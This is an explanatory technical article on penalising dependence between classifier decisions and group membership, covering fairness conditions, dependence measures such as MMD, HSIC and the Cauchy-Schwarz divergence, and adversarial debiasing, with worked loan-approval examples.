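# Training fair classifiers with a dependence penalty: adversarial debiasing, Rényi correlation and the accuracy-fairness trade-off

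## What it means to penalise unfair decisions during training

A dependence penalty is a term that developers add to the training objective of a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) to make its decisions depend less on group membership, such as sex or race. The method is part of fairness in machine learning, a field that deals with automated decisions in areas such as credit, hiring and bail. A classifier that makes few errors overall can still reject one group far more often than another, or make most of its errors on one group. The penalty increases the training loss in either case, and the developer sets by how much.

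### Training for accuracy alone

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer has n past cases. Each has features xᵢ, such as a loan applicant's income and years in work, and a label yᵢ, the recorded outcome. The model f has adjustable parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ scores how far each prediction lies from its label. Training is a search for the θ with the lowest average loss:

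loss(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The developer wants to minimise the expected loss on new people. Fukuchi and Sakuma (2015), in *Neutralized Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalization Neutrality Bound*, explain that the distribution those people come from is unknown, so training minimises the average loss over a sample instead. As del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) point out in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, the fitted model then carries any bias in the sample over to new cases. The formula does not include group membership, so an error counts the same whoever it affects, and a small group contributes little to the average.

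Deleting the sensitive attribute S, the group membership on which decisions should not depend, rarely prevents unfair decisions, because other features predict S. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these features redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, an employer who never asks about race may still have addresses and work histories that predict it well.

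Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, tested the effect of removing sex from census records used to predict whether a person has a high income. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 points. Naïve Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as unrelated within each class, widened the gap in its predictions to about 34 points with sex included and 28 without it. Logistic regression, which weights and sums the features to produce a probability, roughly reproduced the gap in the labels, with 18.9 points when sex was included and 18.4 when it was not.

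### Three fairness conditions and their gaps

Suppose a bank's model decides on 1,000 loan applicants, 500 each in groups A and B. It approves 300 from group A (60%) and 200 from group B (40%). Ŷ = 1 means the model approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant repays, and S is the applicant's group.

Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two sides, here 20 percentage points.

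Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced, requires Ŷ to be independent of S given Y. The groups may differ in approvals, but only as far as they differ in repayment:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

This condition has two gaps, the difference in true positive rates (the share of repayers whom the bank approves) and the difference in false positive rates (the share of defaulters whom it approves). Researchers often report the larger gap or the mean of the two. Equal opportunity keeps only the line for y = 1, so its gap is the difference in true positive rates.

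The parity gap cannot reveal which applicants lose out. Both situations in this table produce the bank's 60% and 40%:

| | Equal repayment: group A | Equal repayment: group B | Unequal repayment: group A | Unequal repayment: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who repay | 300 | 300 | 400 | 200 |
| Approved among them | 270 (90%) | 180 (60%) | 280 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Applicants who default | 200 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
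| Approved among them | 30 (15%) | 20 (10%) | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) |
| Approved in all | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 200 (40%) |

If the two groups repay at the same rate, reliable borrowers in group B fare much worse than those in group A. The equal opportunity gap is 30 points, and the false positive gap is 5 points. If the groups repay at different rates, the model satisfies equalised odds exactly, but the parity gap of 20 points remains.

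That is no accident of the numbers. del Barrio and colleagues show that if S and Y are dependent, and Ŷ depends on Y, then parity and equalised odds cannot both hold. For yes-or-no decisions the algebra is short. Each group's approval rate is its repayment rate times the true positive rate, plus its default rate times the false positive rate. If equalised odds holds, both groups share the same true and false positive rates, and subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

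parity gap = (difference in repayment rates) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

In the unequal case this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. It reaches zero only if the groups repay at the same rate or if approvals are unrelated to repayment. A developer therefore has to choose a condition before writing any penalty.

Hardt and colleagues argue against parity for two reasons. First, a bank could satisfy it by approving sound borrowers in group A and unsound ones in group B, as long as the approval rates match. Second, a perfect model violates parity whenever repayment rates differ between groups. If 80% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, a perfect model would approve those percentages, which violates parity but satisfies equalised odds, as a perfect model always does.

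The weakness of equalised odds is that it treats the label as correct. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, make this point using COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly flagged 44.9% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of white ones, while it missed 28.0% of black and 47.7% of white defendants who did. These are equalised-odds gaps of 21.4 and 19.7 points, where the "positive" prediction is the harmful one. Oneto and Chiappa argue that error rates were the wrong test for this case. Police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, so the record of who reoffended partly reflects where officers patrol, and a model that matched that record perfectly would have no gap but would reproduce the distortion. The same objection applies to the bank if its own past terms pushed some borrowers into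 default. Equalised odds is easiest to defend where the label records something the institution did not cause.

### The penalised objective

With a condition chosen, the developer replaces the ERM objective with

minimise over θ: loss(θ) + λ · dependence(Ŷ, S)

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use this form. The first term is the average loss from before. The second is zero when predictions and group membership are independent and grows as they become more dependent. The penalty weight λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

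The simplest choice for the second term is the parity gap itself. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) contains an objective of this kind, but with weights 1 − λ and λ on the two terms. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the form above, so λ = 0.5 there is equivalent to λ = 1 here. For the bank's model, with the error rate as the loss and λ = 0.5 in the form used here, the 20-point gap adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 to the objective, as much as 100 wrong decisions among the 1,000 applicants. Other choices for the second term include correlations, shared information and how well a second model can guess the group.

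In practice the penalty acts on soft predictions, the probabilities the model produces before a threshold turns them into decisions. Training moves θ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the objective, so it needs quantities that change smoothly with θ. A yes-or-no decision stays the same while an applicant's probability climbs from 0.30 to 0.49, then flips at 0.50. The developer therefore compares average approval probabilities instead of counts of approvals. At each step the training program computes the predictions, their average loss and their dependence on S, adds λ times the dependence to the loss, and updates θ.

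Measuring the dependence separately within each value of Y turns a parity penalty into one for equalised odds. For the bank, that means comparing repayers in group A with repayers in group B, doing the same for defaulters, and adding the results. Using only the repayers gives a penalty for equal opportunity. In the unequal-repayment case, a parity penalty pushes the classifier to reduce the 20-point gap, while the gap-based penalty for equalised odds is already zero. Conditioning on Y also leaves less data for each comparison, and the one between defaulters relies on only 100 people in group A. The error rate that equal opportunity equalises depends on which outcome is labelled positive. Lowy and colleagues describe it as equal *false* positive rates because the negative outcome is the favourable one in their loan example.

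The penalty resembles the ordinary regularisation term that developers add to stop a model from fitting noise, and the two often appear together. Fukuchi and Sakuma note that an ordinary regulariser expresses a prior view about the parameters, such as a preference for small ones, whereas a neutrality term depends on the sample. Kamishima and colleagues use both in one objective and write η for the fairness weight and λ for the other, which can confuse readers who move between papers. A fairness constraint sets a level of unfairness that the model may not exceed, while a penalty only increases the training loss as unfairness grows.

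### Before, during or after training

*Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by when a developer intervenes. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by relabelling borderline cases or giving more weight to favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group. In-processing, which includes dependence penalties, changes the training itself. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's decisions without changing the model. Of the 341 papers in the survey, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some papers counted more than once. The categories can overlap. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), which still uses them, classes weights on data points as pre-processing, although those weights take effect inside the loss.

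Post-processing is the easiest to try. Hardt and colleagues start from any finished yes-or-no classifier and choose four probabilities of approving an applicant, one for each combination of original decision and group. A small linear program finds the best four that satisfy equalised odds, and the bank doesn't need to retrain the classifier. But it must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision. With a penalty, the bank needs S during training, and afterwards only if the model takes S as an input.

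A penalty applied during training can change how the model uses its features, which adjusting finished decisions cannot do. Kamishima and colleagues showed this with an artificial data set containing two features. The first was random noise unrelated to the group, and the second was the same noise shifted up by 1 for one group and down by 1 for the other. Without a penalty, logistic regression gave both features a weight of about 11. With a heavy penalty, the weights became roughly 55 and −53 in one group, and 56 and −54 in the other. The researchers interpreted this as the model tending to ignore the group-dependent feature. The weights suggest a slightly different explanation, in which the large terms nearly cancel and the constant term offsets the shift, so both groups get almost the same score for the same noise value, about twice that value minus 0.5. Under either interpretation, the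 model came to rely on information unrelated to the group.

### Where the method came from

In *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, a 2009 workshop paper, Toon Calders, Faisal Kamiran and Mykola Pechenizkiy posed the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. A year later the same three researchers trained decision trees, choosing each split of the data by its effect on discrimination as well as on accuracy. Kamishima and colleagues then turned the idea into a general penalty, the "prejudice remover", which they presented at a workshop in 2011 and then in the 2012 paper. It measures the information that predictions and the sensitive attribute share, and it can be used with any classifier that models the probability of each outcome directly.

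The first results from Kamishima and colleagues' method were mixed. On the census data, successively heavier penalties cut the gap between men and women from 18.4 points to 14.3, 5.0 and 1.0, while accuracy fell from 85.0% to 84.2%, 80.1% and 76.9%. The last figure is barely better than predicting a low income for everybody, which would be right about 76% of the time on these data. A rival method that Calders and Sicco Verwer had designed for naïve Bayes nearly closed the gap at 81.3% accuracy. Kamishima and colleagues' method was more general, but they conceded that it removed prejudice less efficiently.

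A survey by Hort and colleagues counts fewer than ten papers a year on bias mitigation from 2009 to 2016, then 20 in 2017 and 46 in 2018. The rise followed ProPublica's report on COMPAS and the paper on equalised odds, both from 2016, though we can't tell from the counts how much either contributed. Penalties also became more common. The survey lists five papers on fairness regularisers before 2017 and twelve from 2020 alone. By then researchers were applying penalties to neural networks and trying new measures of dependence, such as the Rényi correlation in *Rényi Fair Inference* (2019).

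### What a practitioner has to do

Software has made the method easy to start. AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, includes the prejudice remover with a default penalty weight of 1.0. That default settles very little; the lightest penalty in the 2012 census results had a weight of 5 and still left a gap of 14.3 points. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Decide which attribute is sensitive, what counts as the favourable outcome, and whether the labels deserve trust. Choose the fairness condition accordingly.
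2. Choose a measure of dependence that suits the condition and the kind of attribute, since some measures miss dependence that others catch.
3. Choose a training procedure that can minimise the combined objective, and check that it still works on the small batches of data that large models require.
4. Train with several values of λ and record the error and the unfairness of each model.
5. Measure the gaps again on people outside the training data, using final decisions instead of soft predictions.
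6. Compare the result with cheaper remedies, above all separate thresholds for each group, and work out who bears the cost of any lost accuracy.

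## Choosing what the penalty measures

### Parity or equalised odds

A bank can work out its parity gap from its approvals alone. For equalised odds it also has to know which applicants would have repaid, and it never finds that out for the people it turned down. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) presents this as a practical advantage of parity and the reason many legal frameworks rely on it. For example, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a test for organisations that use profiling to pick people for closer checks, which compares each group's share of those picked with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that these two shares are equal exactly when parity holds. US law has a looser guideline, the four-fifths rule, under which the lower rate of favourable outcomes should be at least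 80% of the higher one. The bank's approval rates of 40% and 60% give a ratio of 67%, which is below that threshold.

If labels exist, the choice depends on how far the developer trusts them. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, distinguish the recorded label from the quality the decision is about, such as an applicant's ability to repay, which usually cannot be observed directly. They say a model amplifies disparity if its approval rates differ between groups by more than that quality does. A developer who believes the groups do not differ in the quality must therefore object to any gap in approval rates, and so wants parity. If the developer instead believes the labels record the quality accurately, there is reason to prefer equalised odds, under which approval rates cannot differ by more than repayment rates do. This is because the gap in approval rates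 equals the gap in repayment rates times a number that never exceeds 1.

Yeom and Tschantz admit that neither belief is likely to be exactly true, and they propose an intermediate test with a parameter for how biased the labels are. They don't offer a method for making models pass, because a gap may come from bad labels or poor features, and forcing the gap to close would not fix either. That is a good reason to investigate a gap before adding a penalty, but it is less helpful to a developer who has found the cause and cannot get better data.

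The two conditions conflict when repayment rates differ, so reaching parity means giving up equalised odds. Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with 8,000 imaginary mortgage applicants, whom a bank screens before looking at them in detail. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers repay on time, as do 10% of the 2,000 young workers. A classifier that selects 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters in each group satisfies equalised odds, but it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. A second classifier also selects 70% of the repayers in each group, but it reaches parity, selecting 30% of each group, by accepting 10% of the experienced defaulters and 26% of the young ones. Of the 600 young workers it selects, 460 would default, compared with 400 of the 1,800 experienced workers.

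Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, found the same conflict on the Adult census data, in which far more men than women have high incomes. A penalty on the parity gap cut that gap from 16.5 points to 1.3, while the equal opportunity gap rose from 8.4 points to about 20.

Parity therefore suits cases where labels are missing or unreliable. It can make a model useless when the groups actually differ in the trait being predicted. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength under parity between men and women. Equalised odds is the better choice in such cases. Any of the measures below can be used for either condition.

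### Averages, covariance and correlation

The cheapest penalty compares the average soft prediction f, here the probability of approval, in the two groups:

mean gap = | average of f in group A − average of f in group B |

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, includes one version of the penalty each for parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. Computing the penalty takes only one pass through the data. With more than two groups, the developer can add up the differences between each group's average and the overall average.

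Covariance measures whether f and S rise and fall together:

cov(f, S) = (1/n) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)(sᵢ − s̄)

where f̄ and s̄ are the averages. If S is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, the covariance equals the difference in means times π(1 − π), where π is group A's share of the applicants. For the bank's decisions that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.05. If group B made up only 10% of applicants, the same 20-point gap would give 0.018. A covariance penalty with a fixed λ therefore does less for small groups.

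Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of f and S gives the Pearson correlation, which for the bank is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Its square, 0.04, is a convenient penalty because it is never negative. The division also prevents a model from lowering the penalty just by rescaling its scores. Moving every score halfway towards 0.5 halves the mean gap, but changes no decisions if the bank's threshold is 0.5. The Pearson correlation stays the same under this rescaling.

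Covariance and correlation also work for a numerical attribute such as age, but they detect only straight-line trends. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants aged 20, 40 and 60, and approves 30%, 70% and 30% of them respectively. The covariance between approval and age is zero, although approval depends on age.

For yes-or-no decisions and two groups, zero covariance implies independence. Once the group sizes and the total number of approvals are known, the covariance determines the whole table of decisions by group. But the penalty acts on soft predictions, which can take many values, so zero covariance no longer guarantees independence.

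### Equal averages, unequal decisions

Suppose the bank's model gives everyone in group A a score of 0.5. In group B, half the applicants score 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the mean gap, the covariance and the correlation are all zero, and a penalty based on any of them adds nothing to the training loss.

With a threshold of 0.6, the bank approves nobody in group A and half of group B. With a threshold of 0.4, it approves all of group A and still half of group B. Anyone who sees an applicant's score can also tell the applicant's group with certainty. Equal averages would guarantee equal approval rates only if the bank approved each applicant at random, with a probability equal to the score.

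*Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (Li, Perez-Suay and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about predicted incomes. Even if the average prediction is the same for men and women, the top 10% of predictions could all be for one sex if predictions for that sex vary more. Li and colleagues call equal averages "parity-fair in expectation" and reserve "parity-fair" for full independence.

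Milder forms of the problem turn up in ordinary data. Han and colleagues trained models without any penalty on COMPAS, the records of defendants behind the ProPublica report. On average, the decisions differed by 13.4 points between men and women. The researchers also measured the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which was only 5.8 points. The mean gap can never be larger than that area. A mean-gap penalty would have registered at most 5.8 points of a 13.4-point difference in decisions, presumably because many scores lay close to the threshold. (In the two-score case the area is 30 points and the mean gap is zero.)

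### Mutual information and the prejudice remover

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another:

I(Ŷ; S) = Σ P(ŷ, s) ln [ P(ŷ, s) / (P(ŷ) P(s)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of prediction and group. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur under independence, and the total is zero only if the two variables are independent. In the bank's case, 30% of all applicants are approved members of group A and 30% are rejected members of group B, while the other two combinations account for 20% each. Under independence all four would be 25%. The mutual information is

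2 × 0.3 × ln(0.30/0.25) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.25) ≈ 0.020 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. For two groups of equal size, the maximum mutual information between score and group is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the scores in the two-score case reach this maximum.

The obstacle is estimating the joint distribution. Scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and sorting them into bins would create jumps that training cannot follow. Kamishima and colleagues avoided this in the prejudice remover by working with the two possible outcomes instead of the scores:

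1. Average the model's probability of approval within each group to estimate P(ŷ | s).
2. Average it over all applicants to estimate P(ŷ).
3. For each applicant and each outcome, take ln [P(ŷ | s) / P(ŷ)], using the applicant's own group.
4. Multiply by the probability the model gives that applicant for that outcome, and add everything up.

An earlier version of the prejudice remover ran the model on one average applicant per group, instead of averaging the model's outputs, and gave poor approximations. The final version is another comparison of averages. It takes little compute because it needs only group averages, but for the same reason it fails in the two-score case. The average there is 0.5 in each group and 0.5 overall, so every logarithm is ln 1 = 0 and the penalty is zero.

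Mutual information weighs disparities differently from the mean gap. With equal groups and a 10-point gap, the mutual information between approval and group membership is 0.005 nats when the approval rates are 55% and 45%, but 0.026 nats when they are 11% and 1%. This matters when favourable decisions are rare. In the 2012 census results, the heaviest penalty reduced the gap between men and women to 1.0 point, but the normalised mutual information fell only from 0.052 to 0.017. Those figures are consistent with a model that predicts a high income for about 1% of men and no women, which would fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of zero.

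Kamishima and colleagues also report that their objective has many local minima when the penalty is heavy, so training can get stuck. They add that the method cannot directly handle an attribute that is real-valued or has very many values. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) lists the method as unsuitable for more than two groups, which seems too strict, since the 2012 formula sums over any finite set of groups. ERMI, which uses the chi-squared divergence in place of the logarithm, suits small batches of data better.

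### Kernel measures: MMD and HSIC

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / l²)

It equals 1 when the values are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the kernel width l. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel to compare two whole distributions of scores:

MMD² = average k within group A + average k within group B − 2 × average k between A and B

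The result is zero if members of the two groups are as similar to each other as to members of their own group. In the two-score case with l = 0.1, the average similarity is 1 within group A and 0.5 within group B, where half the pairs match and the other half are far apart. The average similarity between the groups is close to 0. The penalty is therefore about 1.5, although every comparison of averages gave zero.

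A zero MMD implies identical distributions only for some kernels. *Fair Feature Distillation for Visual Recognition* (2021) relies on the result that this holds for "universal" kernels, such as the Gaussian. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, MMD² is just the squared difference between the means. The paper also computes MMD separately for each class, which suits equalised odds.

Even a Gaussian kernel can fail in practice if its width l is wrong. In the two-score case, MMD² falls from 0.021 at l = 1 to about 0.000002 at l = 10, which is too small for the penalty to affect training at any reasonable λ. A very narrow kernel makes the penalty large but gives training little guidance. At l = 0.1, moving group B's scores slightly closer to 0.5 hardly lowers the penalty, while the same move at l = 0.5 lowers it about 150 times as much.

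Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, tested several kernel widths and got the best results between 0.1 and 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's predictions. They suggest using that standard deviation as a rule of thumb. Liu and colleagues instead use the median heuristic, a common rule that sets the width from the median distance between data points.

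Prost and colleagues also compared MMD with correlation directly. To equalise false positive rates on the Adult data, they penalised differences between men's and women's scores among people with low recorded incomes. Without a penalty, the model was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive gap of 12 points. The MMD penalty brought the gap below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never brought the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell as low as 65%.

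The researchers attribute this to correlation matching only the mean and variance of the two groups' scores. With a two-valued attribute it matches only the means, which strengthens their argument. But predicting a low income for everybody would leave no gap and be about 76% accurate, and their argument does not explain why accuracy fell below that. The correlation model was probably also poorly trained. In one of Google's production classifiers, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD, with no loss on the main task.

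MMD compares two distributions at a time. To handle more than two groups, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) compares each group's scores with the overall distribution. The computation grows with the number of comparisons. According to *Towards A Scalable Solution for Improving Multi-Group Fairness in Compositional Classification* (2023), the usual implementation uses a separate data stream for each group and each prediction task, so that every batch contains enough people to compare. Ten groups and three tasks would need 30 streams and roughly 30 times the batch size.

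The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) removes the need for separate groups. It uses one kernel for predictions and another for the sensitive attribute, and it is large when people with similar attributes also receive similar predictions:

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH)

K is the n × n matrix of similarities between every two people's predictions, and L is the same for their attributes. H subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. Because any two attribute values can be compared, S can be an age, a category with many values, or several attributes at once. With Gaussian kernels for both predictions and attributes, HSIC detects the dependence on age that covariance missed.

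For two groups, HSIC is a rescaled version of MMD². If L is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC = 2π²(1 − π)² × MMD², where π is one group's share of the data. The factor is 1/8 for equal groups and about 1/62 when one group makes up 10% of the data, so the penalty shrinks faster than covariance does as the minority gets smaller. Li and colleagues warn that HSIC depends heavily on the choice of kernel and the units of measurement, and they offer a normalised version that is less sensitive to both.

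They also set out when an HSIC of zero implies independence. It does for Gaussian and Matérn kernels. With a linear kernel on the predictions, zero means only that the average prediction does not change with S. If both kernels are linear, HSIC is a sum of squared covariances, which can be zero even when the average prediction follows a curved trend in S.

With a linear kernel on the predictions and a squared-error loss, solving a single matrix equation gives the model's best weights. *Fair Kernel Learning* (Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues, 2017) used this for regression, the prediction of numbers instead of categories. The developer can try another penalty weight by solving the equation again, with no iterative training and no local minima. In a test on artificial data, a model that used the sensitive attribute as an input and penalised HSIC had about 30% less error than an unpenalised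 model without the attribute, at the same level of dependence. So a penalty can work better than deleting the attribute, even when the law or the developer's own rules make deletion the obvious first step.

Shkabrii and colleagues apply the HSIC penalty to the features that a neural network computes internally. They prove that linear-kernel HSIC limits the parity gap, measured as the difference between the groups' average outputs. The limit is loose for small groups, because it includes a constant that can be as large as √2 divided by the smallest group's share, or about 14 for a group of 10%. It also covers only averages, so it does not rule out the two-score pattern. In training, they use a Gaussian kernel instead. If HSIC with that kernel reached zero, the features would be independent of the group, and so would every score and decision computed from them.

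### The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence

In December 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty based on the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For two score distributions p and q,

D(p, q) = −ln [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² · ∫ q²) ]

The inequality means that the fraction is at most 1 and equals 1 only if the distributions are identical, so D is zero only then. For yes-or-no decisions, sums replace the integrals. The bank's rates give ∫ p q = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 and ∫ p² = ∫ q² = 0.52, so D = −ln(0.48² / 0.52²) ≈ 0.16.

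For scores, Liu and colleagues estimate D from the same three averages as MMD:

D ≈ ln(average k within A) + ln(average k within B) − 2 ln(average k between A and B)

The two measures also require the same amount of computation, about B² comparisons for a batch of B people, which is modest for the batch sizes used. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence differs from MMD in its use of logarithms. A kernel represents each distribution as an arrow in an abstract space. MMD measures the distance between the arrows' tips, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between the arrows. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² cannot exceed 2, but the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence has no upper limit. It keeps falling steeply as two widely separated groups move closer together, where MMD with a narrow kernel gives training little guidance.

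Liu and colleagues argue that their measure, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, gives a "tighter bound" on unfairness than its rivals. They prove only that, if both distributions are Gaussian, it is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure related to mutual information. A smaller value is not in itself a stronger guarantee, since half the Kullback-Leibler divergence would also be smaller. A developer needs a limit on the gap in decisions for a given value of the penalty, and the inequality does not provide one. They argue only informally that MMD and the mean gap overreact to differences in scale. Their experiments support the measure better than these arguments do.

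### Matching the measure to the model

The table below gives values for the bank's decisions and the two-score case, both with equal groups. The last three rows use a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 on the predictions, and HSIC compares attributes by whether two people belong to the same group.

| Measure | Bank's decisions (60% and 40%) | Two-score case |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Covariance | 0.05 | 0 |
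| Squared Pearson correlation | 0.04 | 0 |
| Mutual information, full distribution | 0.020 | 0.693 |
| Prejudice remover, per person | 0.020 | 0 |
| MMD² | 0.08 | 1.50 |
| HSIC | 0.010 | 0.19 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.16 | 17.3 |

The same 20-point gap produces penalties between 0.010 and 0.20, so a value of λ that works for one measure is a poor guide to the right value for another. A developer who changes the measure, or only the kernel width, has to search for λ again.

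The measures that detect the two-score pattern are also stricter. If scores are independent of group membership, parity holds at every threshold. A bank with one fixed threshold needs parity only at that threshold, and with a stricter measure it may give up accuracy to remove differences among applicants whom it would approve or reject anyway. The stricter measures make most sense when the threshold may change, when branches use different thresholds, or when staff see the score itself. Adversaries and Rényi correlation can also detect dependence that averages miss.

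Computing budget matters less for small models, but pairwise comparisons take a lot of computation when batches are large. In the table, "low" means that computation grows in proportion to the batch size, and "medium" means that it grows with the square of the batch size. The guarantees apply when the penalty is zero over the whole population, but a sample can only provide an estimate of that penalty.

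| Prediction | Sensitive attribute | Budget | Suitable measure | What a zero value guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, one fixed threshold | Two groups | Low | Mean gap or squared correlation | Equal average scores |
| Probability, favourable decisions rare | A few groups | Low | Prejudice remover | Equal average scores |
| Probability, threshold may change | Two groups | Medium | MMD with a Gaussian kernel, or Cauchy-Schwarz | Parity at every threshold |
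| Probability, threshold may change | Several groups | Medium, rising with the number of groups | MMD against the overall distribution, or HSIC with a Gaussian kernel on scores | Parity at every threshold |
| One of several classes | Several groups | Medium | HSIC with Gaussian kernels, on class probabilities or internal features | Independence |
| Number, such as income | Numerical, or several attributes | One matrix equation, for models of moderate size | HSIC with a linear kernel on predictions and a Gaussian kernel on attributes | Average prediction does not vary with the attribute |
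| Number or probability | Numerical, or several attributes | Medium | HSIC with Gaussian kernels on both | Independence |

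## Training against an adversary that guesses the group

The measures in the previous section apply fixed formulas to the predictions, but adversarial debiasing uses a second model, called the adversary. The adversary learns to guess each person's group from the first model's predictions, while training adjusts the first model to make those guesses less accurate. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) applied the idea to fair classification, and *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) developed the version described here. According to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025), AIF360 and Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, both include adversarial methods.

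The best adversary's success rate limits how unequal any decision can be. Suppose the bank approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and the groups are the same size. An adversary that guesses "group A" for everyone approved and "group B" for everyone rejected is right 60% of the time, and 2 × 0.60 − 1 gives the 20-point parity gap. Any decision rule can be used as a guess in this way, so no rule can have a larger parity gap than the best adversary achieves with the same information, as Edwards and Storkey prove. If the best adversary does no better than chance, every rule that uses that information satisfies parity.

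### What the adversary receives

Zhang and colleagues call the first model the predictor. One training step runs as follows:

1. The predictor computes a soft prediction for each person in a batch of data.
2. The adversary turns each prediction into a probability for each group. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(the probability it gave to the person's actual group).
3. The training program changes the adversary's parameters to lower that loss.
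4. The program changes the predictor's parameters to lower the prediction loss and raise the adversary's loss.

The fairness condition depends on the adversary's inputs and training data. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the soft prediction. For equalised odds, it also receives the label Y. If the bank's groups repay at different rates, the label itself helps the adversary guess the group, and the predictor cannot change that. The prediction lowers the adversary's loss further only if it contains information about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, the adversary again receives only the prediction, but the developer trains it only on people with the favourable label.

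In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea of restricting the adversary's data. They predicted high incomes on the Adult census data and trained the adversary on high earners, low earners or an equal mix of both. Training on high earners did most to equalise the treatment of men and women among high earners, training on low earners did most among low earners, and the mix helped on every measure. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women gave fairer but less accurate models than one trained on the natural two-to-one ratio, and its results varied much less over ten runs. In most cases, training the adversary on only 500 people of known sex, 1.5% of the training set, had a significant effect. This matters to a bank that knows the group of only a few customers.

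Beutel and colleagues connected the adversary to a hidden layer, which computes features that the network uses to make its prediction. Requiring these features to hide the group is stricter than requiring fair predictions. Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, recommend the stricter requirement when an organisation passes the features to others whose purposes it doesn't know. A bank that uses only its own model's scores has less reason to accept a possible loss of accuracy.

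### The update and its projection

Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the predictor's parameters θ, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same parameters. A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so subtracting a small multiple of it lowers the loss. Zhang and colleagues update the predictor by

θ ← θ − η [ g − proj_h(g) − αh ]

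Here η is the step size and α is a weight. The projection, proj_h(g) = (g·h / |h|²) h, is the part of g that lies along h.

Take a predictor with two parameters, g = (0.5, 1), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. The projection is (0.5, 0). For a small step, the change in each loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient with the step:

| | Direction subtracted | Change in prediction loss | Change in adversary's loss |
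|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update, g − αh | (0.25, 1) | −1.125η | −0.25η |
| With projection | (−0.25, 1) | −0.875η | +0.25η |

The plain update helps the adversary. Raising the first parameter would make the adversary's guesses worse, but lowering it improves the predictions, and at α = 0.25 the second effect is twice as strong, so the update lowers the parameter. The projection removes the first component of g, leaving only the term that raises the parameter. The predictions still improve, though by about a fifth less than with the plain update.

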